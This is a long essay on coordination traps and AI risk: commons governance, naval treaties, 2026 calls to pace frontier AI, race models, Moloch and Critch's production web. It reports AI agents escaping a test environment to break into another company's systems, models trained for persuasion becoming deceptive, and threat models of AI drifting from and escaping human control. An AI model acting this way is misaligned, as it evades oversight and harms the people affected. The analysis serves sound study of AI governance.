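None of these experiments lasted long enough for people to grow tired of their agreement or look for ways around it. The political scientist Elinor Ostrom studied groups that had shared pastures, forests and irrigation canals for centuries, and in *Governing the Commons* (1990) she listed what the successful ones had in common. They knew who was a member and what each could take. Their rules suited local conditions, and members could help change them. They had monitors who answered to the members, penalties that began small, and cheap ways to settle disputes. Governments let them run their own affairs, and large systems were made up of smaller ones.

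In the Swiss village of Törbel, a rule from 1517 let each villager send only as many cows to the shared summer pasture as he could feed through the winter. Anyone could count the cows, and the official who fined cheats kept half of the money. In parts of Spain, farmers took turns drawing water from a canal. The next farmer in line was usually waiting nearby and had good reason to notice if the one before him took too long. In both places, the people who watched for cheating gained from doing it, so they had less reason to leave enforcement to others.

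Ostrom argues that the main purpose of a small first fine is to reassure the other members. It might not deter a man who would lose his crop if he kept the rules. But most members will keep the rules if they believe that others do, and a fine shows them that cheats get caught. The cheat also learns that people have noticed. If fines started low and rose with each offence, the hundred shopkeepers could forgive a mistake and still punish repeated cheating. Michael Cox, Gwen Arnold and Sergio Villamayor Tomás reviewed 91 later studies in 2010 and found that the evidence mostly supported Ostrom's conditions, though successful groups may have had other advantages that nobody recorded.

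The naval treaties between the world wars met few of these conditions. After 1918 the United States, Britain and Japan were all planning battleships they could hardly afford. In the Washington treaty of February 1922, they agreed with France and Italy to scrap dozens of old and half-built ships, to start almost no new battleships for ten years, and to keep their battle fleets in fixed proportions. Japan could have three tons for every five that Britain or the United States had. In return, the three powers promised not to build new fortifications on many of their Pacific islands, which made it harder for them to attack one another across the ocean.

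The battleship limits held for fourteen years. A battleship took years to build in a large shipyard, so a government could be fairly sure of noticing if a rival was building one. All the signatories also saved a great deal of money. But the treaty limited the size of cruisers, a smaller type of warship, and not their number, and the navies began competing in cruisers instead. A conference in 1927 failed to stop this. The London treaty of 1930 set limits on cruisers for the three largest navies, but France and Italy did not accept them.

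The naval treaties had no inspectors, and some countries cheated on the weight of their ships. When the Italian cruiser *Gorizia* put in to Gibraltar for repairs in 1936, the British discovered that it was well over the weight limit but did nothing. The treaties provided no small penalty. A country that caught another cheating could complain, build more ships itself or abandon the agreement, and Britain did not want to push Italy closer to Germany.

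Cheating did less damage than a change in what Japan wanted. Many of its naval officers had always resented the lower ratio, and the politicians who had accepted it lost power to the armed forces in the early 1930s, as Japan conquered Manchuria and prepared for further expansion. Japan's leaders may once have been in an assurance game, but they no longer were, because they now wanted a larger fleet even if the other countries held back. In December 1934 Japan gave the two years' notice the Washington treaty required. In November 1937 it secretly began building the *Yamato*, a battleship nearly twice as heavy as the treaty had allowed.

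## Are AI developers unable to slow down alone?

Several AI developers now say that they want to slow down, but that doing so alone would achieve little. Battleships were hard to hide, which helped the naval treaties to limit them, but an AI company trains its models inside a data centre, and its rivals may not know what a new model can do until it goes on sale.

### What the developers say

On 4 June 2026, Anthropic, which makes the AI model Claude, set out its position in *When AI builds itself*, by Marina Favaro and Jack Clark. Claude was by then writing more than 80% of the code that the company added to its products, and Favaro and Clark warned that AI systems might come to design their own successors. They thought the world should have the option to slow or temporarily pause the development of the most capable models. They expected that Anthropic would slow down if there were a reliable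 way to check that the other leading developers had done so.

A coordinated pause would require well-funded companies in several countries to stop under the same conditions and to agree in advance on what starts the pause, what ends it and who decides. Favaro and Clark point out that governments have verified arms treaties, but only after decades of building the equipment and trust. A training run is also much easier to hide than a missile silo, and anyone who continued in secret could take the lead. One company could pause immediately, but Favaro and Clark thought this would mainly change which company was in front.

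Employees of several companies published *Pacing the Frontier* (2026) on 28 July, and 1,386 people have now signed it. The signatories ask the US government to support international work on "the technical and governance tools needed to deliberately pace the frontier" as AI takes over AI research. They do not ask any company to slow down now, but they want to be able to arrange a pause if they need one. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network, who had talked to many of the signatories, said "they don't want a pause" (Nolan, 2026, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*).

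The signatories include Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI. Anthropic and OpenAI endorsed the statement. The blogger thezvi, in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, reproduces a rough count from the first evening, based on LinkedIn staff numbers. About 9.8% of Anthropic's employees had signed, 3.3% of OpenAI's and 1.9% of Google DeepMind's.

It is hard to know how much these declarations mean, because even a company that intends to race wants its rivals to slow down, just as a soldier who plans to flee wants his comrades to stand. Fudan University's *Why is Anthropic Calling for a Pause in Frontier Model R&D?* (2026) notes that Anthropic had reportedly filed to go public only days before its June announcement. Alex Bores, a New York legislator, complained that technology companies often say one thing and pay lobbyists to do the opposite,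 and cited OpenAI's efforts to weaken proposals for mandatory audits. Others thought the employees had asked for too little. Nate Soares, who runs a research institute that expects superintelligent AI to be catastrophic, said that if engineers disagreed this much about whether a bridge would collapse, the authorities would close it immediately.

On September 3rd OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, which it called a generational leap. Three days later its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, wrote that no company had solved the safety problems well enough to keep going at full speed for much longer. On the 8th Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic, saying that neither it nor OpenAI was acting responsibly, according to Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026). Coxon had also signed the July statement, and his name is in the copy of the list saved on the first day in *Pacing the Frontier*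 (akrolsmir, 2026). The companies went further on the 12th, when the four biggest AI companies all endorsed a slower pace within nine hours, according to *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026). In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) wrote that "we must slow the pace at which we improve the capabilities" of AI models.

Coxon's resignation may have helped to bring this about, but so much else happened that week that nobody can tell how much it contributed. There is little sign yet that progress has slowed. The research organisation METR measures the length of the tasks an AI system can complete half the time, based on how long they take a skilled person. In "AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure" (November 2026), METR reported that this length was doubling about every 3.6 months.

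### What governments have discussed

The companies mainly cite competition as their reason for not slowing down, while the US government mainly cites China. On the day Coxon resigned, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent argued that the United States could not pause because China would carry on. China called the American companies' proposal a "Cold War tactic", according to TechRadar's *Why are US AI giants calling for ‘Pacing The Frontier’*.

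The two governments have nevertheless begun to talk. After a summit in September, the United States announced a regular dialogue on AI and a channel for reporting AI incidents, according to Axios's "U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions" (September 2026). Presidents Trump and Xi discussed AI again in Shenzhen in November. Trump said they had agreed on the need for some "joint guardrails" but gave no details, as Catherine Thorbecke reports in "The AI arms race has a new front" (December 2026). Bessent said they had also agreed that people must always take part in military decisions made with AI. Voice of America's "US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI..." (November 2026) notes that no written statement included this.

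On 30 November the British Prime Minister, Andy Burnham, proposed a "Manchester Compact" and said Britain would pursue it while chairing the G20 group of large economies in 2027. The Prime Minister's Office says in "We need to draw a line in the sand - humans must remain in control of AI" (November 2026) that the compact would cover human oversight, independent checks and the disclosure of risks and incidents. Neither this proposal nor anything the United States and China have announced limits how fast anyone may develop AI. But a later limit would need inspectors and incident reports, among other things.

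A government can already make companies within its own country stop. In June the US Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to cut off foreigners' access to its two newest models, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *Why Anthropic Is Sounding the Alarm on the Next Generation of AI*. Anthropic suspended both models entirely for several weeks, and officials also made OpenAI delay the full release of GPT-5.6. These orders concerned who could use a model, and a limit on training would be harder to police. The US government could still slow all American companies down together, but the United States would then be slowing down alone.

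### A walkout by researchers

Researchers could also act without their employers. In May 2026 a contributor to an online forum proposed an assurance contract for people who work on frontier AI. Once enough researchers across the leading companies had signed, they would all stop capability work, which makes models more powerful, for a set number of months. They could take leave, walk out, or come to work but do only safety research.

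The list of companies included Alibaba and DeepSeek in China as well as five American ones. A website would show how many people had signed at each company without naming the company, so that signatories could see when the trigger was near and prepare for it. A survey would come first, to find out on what terms researchers would join.

The scientists who agreed not to make mirror bacteria partly inspired this idea, but AI researchers would have more to lose. They could lose their jobs, and foreigners on some American work visas would then have 60 days to find a new sponsor. Researchers in China might face worse than dismissal. The organiser would also need to verify that signatories work at these companies without exposing them to their employers, and the proposal includes no safe way to do this. One reader objected that companies a few months behind the leaders would also have to join, or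 they would catch up.

It remains a proposal, which the person who made it could not lead and offered to anyone who wanted to try. More than a thousand employees took a position together by signing *Pacing the Frontier*, though nearly a quarter of the early signatories withheld their names. Their signing does not show that anyone would give up several months' pay.

### When another company takes the work

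A company that refuses work may see a rival take it, as George's keener colleague would have taken the job. Early in 2026 the US Defense Department wanted to use Claude for any lawful purpose. Anthropic refused to drop its bans on using it for mass surveillance of Americans or in fully autonomous weapons ("Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War", February 2026). On 27 February President Trump told federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products, and within hours OpenAI announced that it would supply models for the Defense Department's classified networks.

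The Department of War could replace Anthropic as a supplier. But OpenAI said in "Our agreement with the Department of War" (February 2026) that its contract also ruled out mass domestic surveillance and the use of its models to direct autonomous weapons. If so, the department changed suppliers without gaining the uses that Anthropic had refused. Critics doubted that OpenAI's wording was as strict as Anthropic's, and outsiders cannot tell who is right without seeing how the military uses the models.

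### When does racing pay?

Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* describes the companies' position as "the classic prisoner's dilemma." But they may be in an assurance game, in which each company would prefer to slow down if the others did. In that case, they mainly need a way to check that the others are slowing down.

In *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026) work out when each description fits. They model two countries trying to build superintelligence, AI that greatly outperforms people at nearly all economically relevant work. Each country either races or pauses. Pausing here means putting safety first and accepting slower progress, so a country that pauses can still win. A country that races and wins has a 15% chance of losing control of its AI, which is equally bad for both countries.

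The table applies their formulas to two equally capable countries, A and B, and shows A's expected payoffs. B's position is the same. Winning safely is worth 100 and losing safely is worth 0. If only one country races, it wins about 82% of the time.

| | Disaster costs each country 100 | Disaster costs each 400 | Disaster costs each 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both pause | 50 | 50 | 50 |
| A races, B pauses | 57.2 | 20.4 | −53.1 |
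| A pauses, B races | 6.0 | −30.8 | −104.4 |
| Both race | 27.5 | −17.5 | −107.5 |

If a disaster means a loss of 400, for example, winning a race is worth 85% of 100 minus 15% of 400, or 25. A country that races alone has an 82% chance of winning, so racing alone is worth about 20.

The first column is a prisoner's dilemma. The second is an assurance game, in which A should pause if it thinks B is at least 31% likely to pause. In the third, A should pause even if B races. A will probably lose the race, but it might win, and because A is the careful country, that chance lowers the risk of disaster from 15% to about 12%. The game stops being a prisoner's dilemma when the loss from a disaster exceeds about 159, and above about 886 pausing is best whatever the other country does.

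Reducing the prize has a similar effect. Suppose a disaster means a loss of only 100, but the country that loses a safe race still gets 23 or more, perhaps because it can buy the winner's medicines and isn't at the winner's mercy. Racing alone then has a lower payoff than pausing together, and the first column becomes an assurance game too. Uncertainty about how to build superintelligence also helps, because cutting corners is then less likely to decide who wins. If Roussel and colleagues' measure of uncertainty doubles, the two thresholds fall from 159 and 886 to about 76 and 216.

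One country may also be ahead of the other. Suppose A would win 88% of the time if both took the same care. When the loss from a disaster is between about 135 and 356, A should pause whatever B does, but B should race, because that raises its chance of winning from 12% to 38%. A can therefore slow down alone and has good reason to, but this does not give B a reason to do the same.

Roussel and colleagues argue that governments are coming to see the loss of control as more harmful, and cite open letters, opinion polls and the AI safety institutes that several countries set up in 2023 and 2024. Two of the group work for the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for a ban on superintelligence. But in September Bessent said that if China pulled ahead on AI, "nothing else matters," which suggests the opposite about the US government. Someone with that view belongs in the first column, however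 worried the researchers are.

### When the disaster is shared

In the table, a worse disaster gives countries a stronger reason to pause. Tan (2026) argues in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* that it gives them no reason to pause.

In Tan's model, two players compete to deploy artificial general intelligence (AGI), a system that can do all the intellectual work people can. Suppose the winner's prize is worth 100, deployment costs 10, and there is a 50% chance of a disaster in which each player loses 300. The player who deploys first can expect 50 from the prize, minus 150 for the risk of disaster and 10 for deployment, or −110. The other player gets no prize but faces the same risk, and can expect −150. Going first is better by 40. If each player would lose 3,000 in a disaster instead, the figures are −1,460 and −1,500, and going first is still better by 40.

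Tan calls the result a "suicide region", in which players deploy even though they expect to end up worse off. In the first example, they would do this for any prize worth between 20 and 320. When the disaster causes a loss of 3,000, the upper limit rises to 3,020.

The arithmetic is right, but it only compares deploying first with letting the other player deploy first, and leaves out the possibility that neither deploys. Even if that outcome is worth zero to both players, it is much better than −110, and two players who trusted each other would wait. Tan acknowledges that the model describes a race already under way, in which each player assumes the other will accelerate.

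The size of the disaster matters again when a player isn't certain what the rival will do. Suppose that if one player waits, the rival will deploy with probability *q*, and otherwise nobody will. Waiting then has an expected payoff of −150*q*, which is better than the −110 from racing if *q* is below about 73%. If the disaster means a loss of 3,000, waiting is better if *q* is below about 97%. So the worse the disaster, the more certain a player has to be that the rival will deploy for racing to make sense.

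Tan also considers a player who thinks its own AI would be safer than its rival's, which may describe some of the companies better. If it puts its own chance of success at 50% and the rival's at 40%, coming second is worth −180 instead of −150, and the advantage of going first rises from 40 to 70. If a disaster is worth −3,000, the advantage is 340. The people most afraid of a disaster then have the strongest reason to race, as long as they trust themselves more than their competitors. Tan thinks the leaders of Anthropic, OpenAI and Elon Musk's xAI have all reasoned like this, though they can't all be right that their own company is the safest.

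A promise to share the prize would help here too. If the player who came second received 40% of it, both would expect −130 and neither would gain by going first. Tan also suggests making developers legally liable for the harm they cause. Courts could not collect damages after an extinction, but the threat of ruinous damages for smaller accidents might make a company more careful before deploying anything.

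Tan expects that smaller disasters will not slow the race, because the winner still takes everything. A partial test came in July 2026, when OpenAI disclosed that its AI agents had escaped from a test environment and broken into the systems of another company, Hugging Face. OpenAI then paused some of its model training, although no rival had agreed to do the same. It released GPT-6 Astra about six weeks after the disclosure. So a developer can slow down alone, at least briefly and after a serious scare.

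### Restraint without an agreement

*The Tragedy of Productivity* (Dasdan, 2026) proves that if any number of developers are in a prisoner's dilemma, the only equilibrium of a single round is for all of them to accelerate. Dasdan thinks it plausible that AI developers are in one but says that the paper does not establish this. The theorem also does not show that the bad outcome has to last when developers interact repeatedly. An earlier version of the theorem, which Dasdan corrected in November, seemed to imply that some harmful competitions must continue.

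In *Cooperating Against Catastrophe*, the economists Fudenberg and Koh (2026) study two companies that can change how fast they develop AI at any time and care only about their own profits. Safety research advances steadily, but more slowly than a company can improve its models at full speed. If either company's models get ahead of safety research, both companies risk a disaster that would permanently end their profits.

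Suppose a company's profits grow by 40% a year from its own full-speed progress and shrink by 20% a year from its rival's. If both companies race, each one's profits grow by 20% a year. If both go at half speed, which we assume is the fastest that safety research allows, their profits grow by 10% a year with no risk of disaster. Going slowly together therefore loses each company 10 percentage points of growth a year. If racing carries a constant risk of disaster below about 10% a year, both companies do better by racing. They will not keep to the safe speed even if each can see exactly what the other is doing.

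Between 10% and 20%, going slowly together and racing together are both equilibria. A leading company that slows down while its rival keeps racing gives up 20 points of growth and is safe only until the rival catches up. Above 20%, slowing down alone is still worth it for a while, so racing together is no longer an equilibrium. Faster safety research makes restraint easier because companies give up less by keeping to its pace. If safety research allowed them to go at 90% of full speed, the two thresholds would fall to 2% and 4%.

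These results are encouraging because companies could restrain each other without a treaty, but alarming because most people would want them to slow down long before the chance of disaster reached 10% a year. The companies in the model ignore the harm a disaster would do to everyone else. This externality is a good reason for governments to step in even if the companies are not trapped.

A company that slows down alone may also lose less than people assume. In one of Fudenberg and Koh's examples, a leader slows down until its rival catches up and then races again. Its expected profits are only about 1.5% lower than if it had raced from the start. But a leader whose models are already far ahead of safety research will keep racing, because it would have to wait too long for safety to catch up.

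### Hidden progress

Companies use their newest models internally before releasing them, so they can make progress in secret. Fudenberg and Koh find that this makes restraint harder, because a company that cheats can build a lead before its rival responds. Suppose growth rates are as above and companies discount future profits at 30% a year. If racing brings an 11% annual risk of disaster, restraint can last only if the companies discover each other's progress within about six months. At a 15% risk, restraint can survive a delay of about three years, because the company that cheats is also in more danger.

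Dasdan gives a condition for cooperation to hold when cheating may go unnoticed. In the example of the quiet trenches, where each side always noticed a shot, the chance of another day had to be above one in three. If each side had only a one in ten chance of noticing, the chance of another day would have to be above five in six. Good inspection can therefore make up for some impatience.

A very large data centre is hard to hide, but outsiders cannot easily tell whether its computers are training a new model or answering customers' questions. Anthropic's proposal therefore depends heavily on verification. Favaro and Clark warn that everyone could end up less safe if the careful developers stopped and the careless ones only pretended to.

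### Is it really a race?

Katja Grace, who studies the future of AI, argued in "Let's think about slowing down AI" (2022) that people are too quick to assume that AI development is an arms race. If the winner's AI would probably kill everyone, including the winner, racing is foolish even if others are doing it. Grace also listed valuable technologies that people have held back. For example, American regulators stopped human trials of strep A vaccines for about thirty years, although the bacterium kills around half a million people a year. Societies can therefore forgo large benefits, but a country that had developed the vaccine anyway would not have gained power over the others.

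In "Against racing to AGI" (2025), Leonard Dung and Max Hellrigel-Holderbaum argue that the winner of a race might not be able to dominate the losers, and that racing would make both nuclear war and the loss of control over AI more likely. They also argue that a country can try to change whether its rival races, by offering cooperation or through deterrence. In the example based on Tan's model, waiting would become the better choice for a country if it lowered the probability of its rival going ahead from 90% to 70%.

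People who favour racing can reply that a government may not know whether it has moved its rival from 90% to 70%. That is a fair objection to trusting China's or America's word, but also a reason to fund better inspection. If American and Chinese companies each race because they expect the other side to, each side's expectation helps make the other's correct.

### The case for speed

Some people think that slowing down would be a mistake even if everyone did it. The investor Marc Andreessen wrote in "The Techno-Optimist Manifesto" (2023) that any slowing of AI will cause deaths. Amodei shares some of this concern. He thinks AI could cure most major diseases within five to ten years, and his father died of an illness that became curable a few years later.

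About 60 million people die each year. If advanced AI would prevent a third of these deaths, each year of delay would mean 20 million more. Extinction would kill more than 8 billion people. By this rough calculation, a year's delay would prevent more deaths than it caused if it lowered the chance of extinction by more than about a quarter of a percentage point. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, puts the chance that AI will kill everyone within ten years at more than 10%. If he is right, the delay would need to remove only a small part of the risk. But if the risk is one in a thousand, even removing all of it would not justify waiting a year, at least if only the people now alive count.

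The delay also has to make AI safer, and waiting alone might not do that. *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety* supports restraint but accepts that it could be the wrong choice on balance even while a significant risk remains, for example if the only available way to slow down was bad. The essay also argues against safety researchers giving up technical work to campaign for a slowdown, because any time gained is more useful if they know how to use it.

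The value of slowing down may also depend on when it happens. One commentator quoted by thezvi used to think slowing down was pointless, because a year's pause in the days of GPT-2, a much weaker model from 2019, would have changed nothing. He changed his mind when he saw how much AI agents were speeding up the best safety researchers, and now thinks an extra six months could be decisive.

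## Why would a misaligned optimiser be hard to stop if people could stop serving it?

A slowdown would give people more time before anyone builds a dangerous AI system, but they might waste that time and build one anyway. The system would run on computers that people own, power and repair. Like the little girl's war, it would need people to take part, so it may seem unable to do much harm once they turned against it.

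Many writers on AI doubt this, partly because of collective action problems. A misaligned optimiser is a system that effectively pursues a goal differing from what the people it affects want. The argument that such a system could survive general dislike goes roughly like this:

1. An institution can pursue a goal that its members do not share.
2. All of its members may prefer it to stop.
3. None of them can stop it alone, and anyone who leaves alone is worse off.
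4. So an institution can survive even if everyone in it dislikes it.
5. An AI system that rewarded each user privately while harming them all would put its users in the same position, so it could survive in the same way.

Suppose 1,000 firms can each use an AI adviser. It raises the user's profits by 10 a year, but its tricks cost each of the 1,000 firms 0.03. If they all use it, each gains 10 and loses 30, so each is 20 worse off than if nobody used it. If one firm stops alone, it gives up the gain of 10 but still loses 29.97 because of the other 999, so it is 29.97 worse off instead of 20. Every manager may therefore keep using the adviser even if they all understand this.

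Basu's kingdom and Taylor's prisoners show that the institution in step 4 is possible. Real cases are usually less clear-cut. For example, many of the students who used TikTok did not want a world without it. An institution that can survive even though people dislike it may still collapse, as footbinding did.

Step 5 has a bigger gap because an AI adviser normally has an off switch controlled by one company, while Alexander's country of electric shocks has none. When Anthropic suspended two of its models in June 2026, the users did not have to agree on anything. The users' collective action problem therefore matters only if the people who control the switch cannot stop either, or if the system has escaped their control.

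### Three ways to use the argument

Some people use the argument as an analogy for AI. They say that markets, armies and companies already push towards results that hardly anyone inside them wants, so we have met misaligned optimisers before and found them hard to stop. This claim needs evidence that such an institution has a goal of its own and keeps pursuing it when its members try to change it. Even then, we would learn something about AI only if AI systems shared the features that make institutions hard to stop.

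Others claim that people will build dangerous systems and keep them running because they fail to coordinate. Dung uses this as one of four premises in *The argument for near term human disempowerment through AI*, which concludes that humanity will permanently lose power to AI by 2100. Dung argues that if an AI capable of this can be built, incentives and coordination problems will lead somebody to build it. Testing the claim requires evidence from developers about whether they really want everyone to stop and whether they carry on after seeing the danger. Their behaviour in 2026 gives the claim some support, though OpenAI unilaterally paused some training after its agents broke into another company.

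A capable system that people wanted to switch off might also make each of them a separate offer, so that nobody found it worthwhile to act. This claim needs evidence that such offers would work on people and that AI systems would make them.

### Rats that stop making art

The most influential general theory of these traps comes from *Meditations on Moloch* (Alexander, 2014). It describes "multipolar traps", in which competitors must give up something they value or lose to those who do. Alexander calls these traps Moloch, after an ancient god to whom people were said to sacrifice their children. Allen Ginsberg had used the name in his poem *Howl* for everything monstrous about modern civilisation. Alexander uses it because a system can look as if somebody designed it to be cruel even when nobody is in charge.

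One of his fourteen examples is an island of rats. The first arrivals have plenty to eat and make art in their spare time. They multiply until food is short. Then one group gives up art to spend more time looking for food, and a few more of its young survive. Art can then become rare without any rat deciding that it is worthless. If the group starts as 1% of the rats and grows 5% faster than the rest in each generation, it will be the majority after about 95 generations and 99% of the population after about 190.

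The shopkeepers keep opening on Sundays because each of them calculates that it pays. Among the rats, art would disappear even if the artists refused to make any such calculation, because the artists themselves would disappear. Alexander thinks the same happens to companies that pay more than they must, and to tribes that would rather hunt than farm. After each sacrifice, the competitors are in much the same position relative to each other, but they have all lost what they gave up.

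If nothing limited competition, nothing good would be left. Alexander names four things that limit it and argues that technology could weaken each of them.

| Restraint | Example | How technology could weaken it |
|---|---|---|
| Spare resources | A dead whale sinks to the sea floor and feeds the animals there well until they multiply | Digital minds that can copy themselves could quickly use up any surplus |
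| Physical limits | Slaves who get no food or sleep do little work | Drugs could keep people working for longer, and robots need neither food nor sleep |
| Competition that serves human values | A coffee plantation has to please its customers and attract workers | Machines could replace the workers |
| Coordination | Governments forbid what no company could afford to give up alone | Untraceable markets could evade the law, and a superintelligence could overpower everyone else together |

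The third restraint explains why Alexander doesn't simply oppose markets. He considers it one of civilisation's greatest achievements that companies get rich by pleasing customers and politicians win office by pleasing voters. But the connection between success and pleasing people is fragile. If a poisonous pesticide would raise a plantation's yield without its customers knowing, competition will push the plantation to use it.

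Alexander expects that, without an extraordinary effort, either a superintelligence will pursue some arbitrary goal and destroy everything else, or digital minds will compete until they have edited out love, art and eventually consciousness. A single country could not escape by protecting its own way of life, because less scrupulous countries would overtake it. He proposes building a "Gardener", a superintelligence that shares human values and has enough power to end the competition everywhere.

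### Why is so much left?

In *Moloch Hasn't Won*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz asks why the world contains so many nice things if competition destroys them. He finds that most of Alexander's examples have turned out better than the theory suggests. Poison does not keep getting into the coffee. Most employers pay more than the minimum wage. The United States has complained for years that its allies spend too little on defence, even though arms races should push military budgets ever higher.

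His explanation is that competition is almost never perfect. In economics, perfect competition means many sellers offer identical products, anyone can enter the market, and buyers are fully informed. The price then falls to the cost of making one more unit, and a seller who spends anything extra on kindness goes out of business. Real sellers have loyal customers, good locations or better products, so they can afford some kindness.

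Perfect competition drives down profits, but it keeps wages at subsistence level only if the number of workers grows whenever wages rise. For most of the past two centuries, people have tended to have fewer children as they grew richer. That tendency would no longer protect wages if employers could copy digital workers as easily as software.

In a reply to Alexander, the blogger José Luis Ricón adds that people, unlike evolution, can see a trap coming. The two rival payment companies that became PayPal merged in 2000 because each feared that a crash would ruin both before they finished fighting. Ricón also cites studies that found no race to the bottom in pollution or environmental certification, though he accepts there is some evidence of one in employment protection.

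Ricón thinks that many traps would disappear if people were 95% selfish instead of 100%. We can check this with one of Alexander's examples. A thousand fish farms share a lake, and each would earn $1,000 a month in clean water. But each farm's waste costs every farm $1 a month, so they all earn nothing. If every farm runs a filter that costs $300 a month, each earns $700, but a farm that then turns off its filter earns $999.

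An owner who turns off his filter gains $299 and costs the others $999 in total. If he values a dollar of theirs at 5 cents, he counts their loss as about $50 and still turns it off. He would have to value it at about 30 cents to leave the filter on. If the lake had 10,000 farms, each doing the same damage to every other, 3 cents would be enough. So a little altruism can solve some of these problems, but not the original one. Ricón also proposes an assurance contract that a court would enforce.

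Alexander later qualified his own theory in *Studies On Slack* (2020), where he points out that competition can be too intense even to produce good competitors. A species partway to evolving an eye may spend energy on the useless early stages and die out before the eye works. With no competition, eyes would not spread either. The best results come from somewhere in between, which suggests that the aim should be to moderate competition rather than abolish it.

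An experiment with AI shows how competitors can begin to sacrifice honesty. In "Moloch's Bargain" (2025), Batu El and James Zou trained language models to win over simulated audiences. A 6.3% rise in sales came with 14% more deceptive marketing, and a 4.9% gain in votes came with 22.3% more disinformation. On social media, engagement rose by 7.5% and disinformation by 188.6%, even though the models had been instructed in all three settings to stay truthful. The 188.6% rise may be from a low level, and real customers can remember who lied to them. But the experiment supports Alexander's point about the pesticide, because training rewarded the models for persuasion and they became less honest where dishonesty was more persuasive.

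Mowshowitz and Ricón show that competition usually leaves room for other values, but Alexander fears that technology will remove the reasons it does. Neither Mowshowitz nor Ricón claims to have answered the argument about superintelligence, and Mowshowitz says that what protects us now would not work against artificial general intelligence.

### Are companies already misaligned optimisers?

In 2017 the science fiction writer Ted Chiang published an essay in BuzzFeed about Elon Musk's example of an AI that picks strawberries and, to pick more of them, covers the whole world in strawberry fields. *Ted Chiang on ethical blindness, capitalism and the rogue impulses* (2022) reprints long extracts in which Chiang says that technology companies, like this AI, pursue a goal obsessively, destroy competitors and ignore the consequences.

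Chiang used to find it odd that an AI could be clever enough to take over the world but never ask whether this was a good idea. Then he decided that companies are machines that lack the same insight. The people who run them are capable of it, but capitalism doesn't reward them for using it. He concluded that fear of superintelligence reflects how businessmen think more than it reflects any real threat.

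In *Maybe The Real Superintelligent AI Is Extremely Smart Computers* (2018), Scott Alexander accepted the likeness but rejected the conclusion. People at Facebook know that offline friendships are valuable, he wrote, but the company has no incentive to act on this knowledge. A superintelligence might likewise understand human values without caring about them. Alexander argued that the likeness therefore makes a dangerous AI easier to imagine. A fusion power plant would resemble a star, but nobody concludes from this that we will never build one. He also objected that the fear did not start with billionaires, since the philosopher Nick Bostrom and Eliezer Yudkowsky developed it before the technology industry became interested.

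Some of Alexander's readers thought he had missed the point, because Chiang was using AI to criticise capitalism and did not need to settle whether AI was dangerous. That fairly describes most of the essay, but Chiang also dismissed the fear of AI, and on this Alexander has the better argument. One reader added that the two worries are connected, since companies that care mainly about money are the most likely to build a dangerous AI. The novelist Charles Stross, who calls companies "slow AI", uses them to predict how computers might behave, which is a more natural use of the comparison.

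Chiang's remedy was for companies to "wake up". *Corporations are robots, my friend* (2017), which discusses his essay, quotes him as hoping they will recognise the consequences of their behaviour. That insight would help a company that was harming itself by mistake, but it would do much less for one of the 1,000 firms with the AI adviser, whose managers may already understand the consequences. Chiang seems to have moved towards this view. According to NAB Amplify, he described the economy in a later interview as a treadmill of our own making that we can get off only if we all agree to.

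Companies are mixed evidence about how hard an AI system would be to stop. They can go on doing harm for decades while many of their employees disapprove. But a court can dissolve a company, its staff can leak its secrets, and it cannot copy itself onto another continent overnight. Even if companies are misaligned optimisers, governments have often managed to restrain them.

### The production web

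In 2021, the AI researcher Andrew Critch described how competition between companies might end in human extinction. *TASRA* (2023), a survey of AI risks he wrote with the computer scientist Stuart Russell, includes a version of the story.

It begins with software that can do a manager's job. Companies that adopt it make decisions faster, so they prefer to trade with other companies that have adopted it, and the rest adopt it too or fail. Software then takes over other jobs in the same way. Eventually the automated companies can supply each other with everything they need, forming what Critch calls a production web. People receive many cheap and excellent products, but regulators can't follow how the companies make them, and even board members can't tell whether their companies are serving humanity or merely appeasing it. By the time people are sure that something is wrong, they depend on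 the web for basic needs and it is too well defended to shut down. It gradually uses up resources that people need and machines don't, such as farmland, drinking water and oxygen.

Critch tells the story several times, with engineers losing their jobs before managers, or with banks adapting instead of falling behind, and it ends the same way each time. He argues that some processes lead to the same result no matter who carries out each step, so stopping one company would not help. He compares such a process to a group of friends walking to a restaurant, where it can be easier to persuade the whole group to eat somewhere else than to persuade one person to drop out.

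Paul Christiano, another AI safety researcher, asked in a public exchange with Critch why the companies would do this if their AI systems were working properly. He argued that a well-aligned company would also automate, trade quickly and grow, but would then give the proceeds to its owners, who would want food and air. He asked why its automated chief executive wouldn't explain to the board what was happening, and why, if oxygen was running out, the machines wouldn't work as hard to secure it as they did to build factories.

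Critch answered that the boards would loosen their own control. At first the automated chief executive meets the board regularly to check that it is doing what the board wants. These meetings slow the company down, so the board tells it to hold fewer of them. When the chief executive warns that its decisions will drift from the board's wishes, the board tells it to go ahead anyway. Every board wishes the others would stop doing this, but they never reach an agreement, and Critch notes that competition law might hinder one.

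He also objected to treating alignment as something a system either has or lacks. A very nearly aligned system may not be good enough if small errors build up. If each decision preserved 99.99% of a company's remaining loyalty to its owners, about 37% would be left after 10,000 decisions and practically nothing after a million. This assumes that nobody corrects the errors. Christiano replied that a system that keeps its owners happy day to day while drifting from what they really want is a standard example of misalignment.

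They also disagreed about how much a company would lose by caring for people. Christiano thought it would lose very little. Suppose most owners reinvest 99% of their income and one reinvests only 95%, spending the rest on human needs. He estimated that this owner's share of the economy would fall by about half by the time the economy had grown 10,000-fold. If wealth grows in proportion to the amount reinvested, the fall is nearer a third. Either way, competition works far too slowly to starve anyone. Critch was more worried about the early years, when a slightly more ruthless group inside one country might give that country an advantage and lead rival countries to copy the group's methods.

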